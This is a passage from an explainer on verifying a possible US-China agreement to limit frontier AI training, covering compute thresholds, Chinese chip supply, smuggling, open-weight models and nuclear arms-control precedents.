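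A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would already miss many frontier models, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less to train. backslashN called this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Such agreements are becoming harder to rely on, but the conclusion is too strong for now, since a training run just below 10²⁶ operations still takes almost 100,000 chips for a month.

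Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on a different measure: pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text after the main phase of training. Better training methods lower the loss, so the limit wouldn't need adjusting each time training became more efficient. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, which a laboratory could use to make its model much more capable while staying within the limit.

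### Why is China a hard case?

China makes some of its own chips, so American export records can't show how many chips it has. One percent of Huawei's expected output for 2026 would be equivalent to 8,800 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 33 days. Inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories, and the draft treaty would close any factory that refused. Beijing has spent years building this industry to escape American control and would be reluctant to accept those terms.

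Smuggled chips add more uncertainty. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of their number differ by enough chips to fill about 130 clusters of 10,000. Chinese companies would also have to admit to owning them, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty, which the US government would find hard to grant while prosecuting the smugglers.

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are easier to check, because the host country can inspect them. Washington's November rule sets its licensing limit at about 760 H200s. That many chips would take 38 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so the rule covers most sites that could quickly exceed that limit. A customer could still split a training run between several smaller sites. This is inefficient today, but Harack and colleagues assume it will become practical.

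No agreement can recall the open-weight models that Chinese companies have already published. The draft treaty limits further training instead, but on the drafters' assumptions, 16 H100 chips could do 10²³ training operations in 73 days. The draft also limits an unregistered group of chips to 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes even in its compact form, so it wouldn't fit, but many smaller models would.

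Secrecy is an obstacle on both sides. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chips, so Beijing would hardly trust monitoring features that an American company had built into its products. American companies are just as protective. Anthropic gave evaluators access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed from the published version most of what they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, and an inspector from Beijing would represent the government of some of those developers.

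China would have at least as much to verify as the United States, because most of the world's AI chips are in America. Chinese officials also have no more reason to trust American declarations than American officials have to trust Chinese ones.

### Does verification have to be complete?

Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for the United States, argued that verification is good enough if it reveals any militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, a few hidden chips don't matter, so the question is how large a violation must be to count as militarily significant.

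A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips has 0.2% of Google's computing power, but in ten months it could train a model with at least as many operations as most of 2026's Claude models used. The developers would also need chips for experiments, which would compete with the training run. A secret project of this size might therefore stay fairly close to the frontier, but it would struggle to get far ahead. Partial verification could be enough for an agreement that slows the leading companies, because neither country would lose much if the other cheated a little. It isn't enough for people who believe, as Scher and colleagues do, that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

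Nuclear testing offers a precedent for a partial agreement. In early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban differed mainly over the number of on-site inspections allowed each year (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, but that summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, and left out underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly begin by covering data centres with more than 10,000 chips, and lower the threshold as inspectors got better at finding smaller ones.

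Both countries could prepare for verification before agreeing on any limit. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. Scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere have begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) argues that verification could allow the two countries to cooperate on a wider range of risks.

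The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but it did not take effect until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to measure an AI training run of known size in one data centre in each country, using a model its developer had already published.
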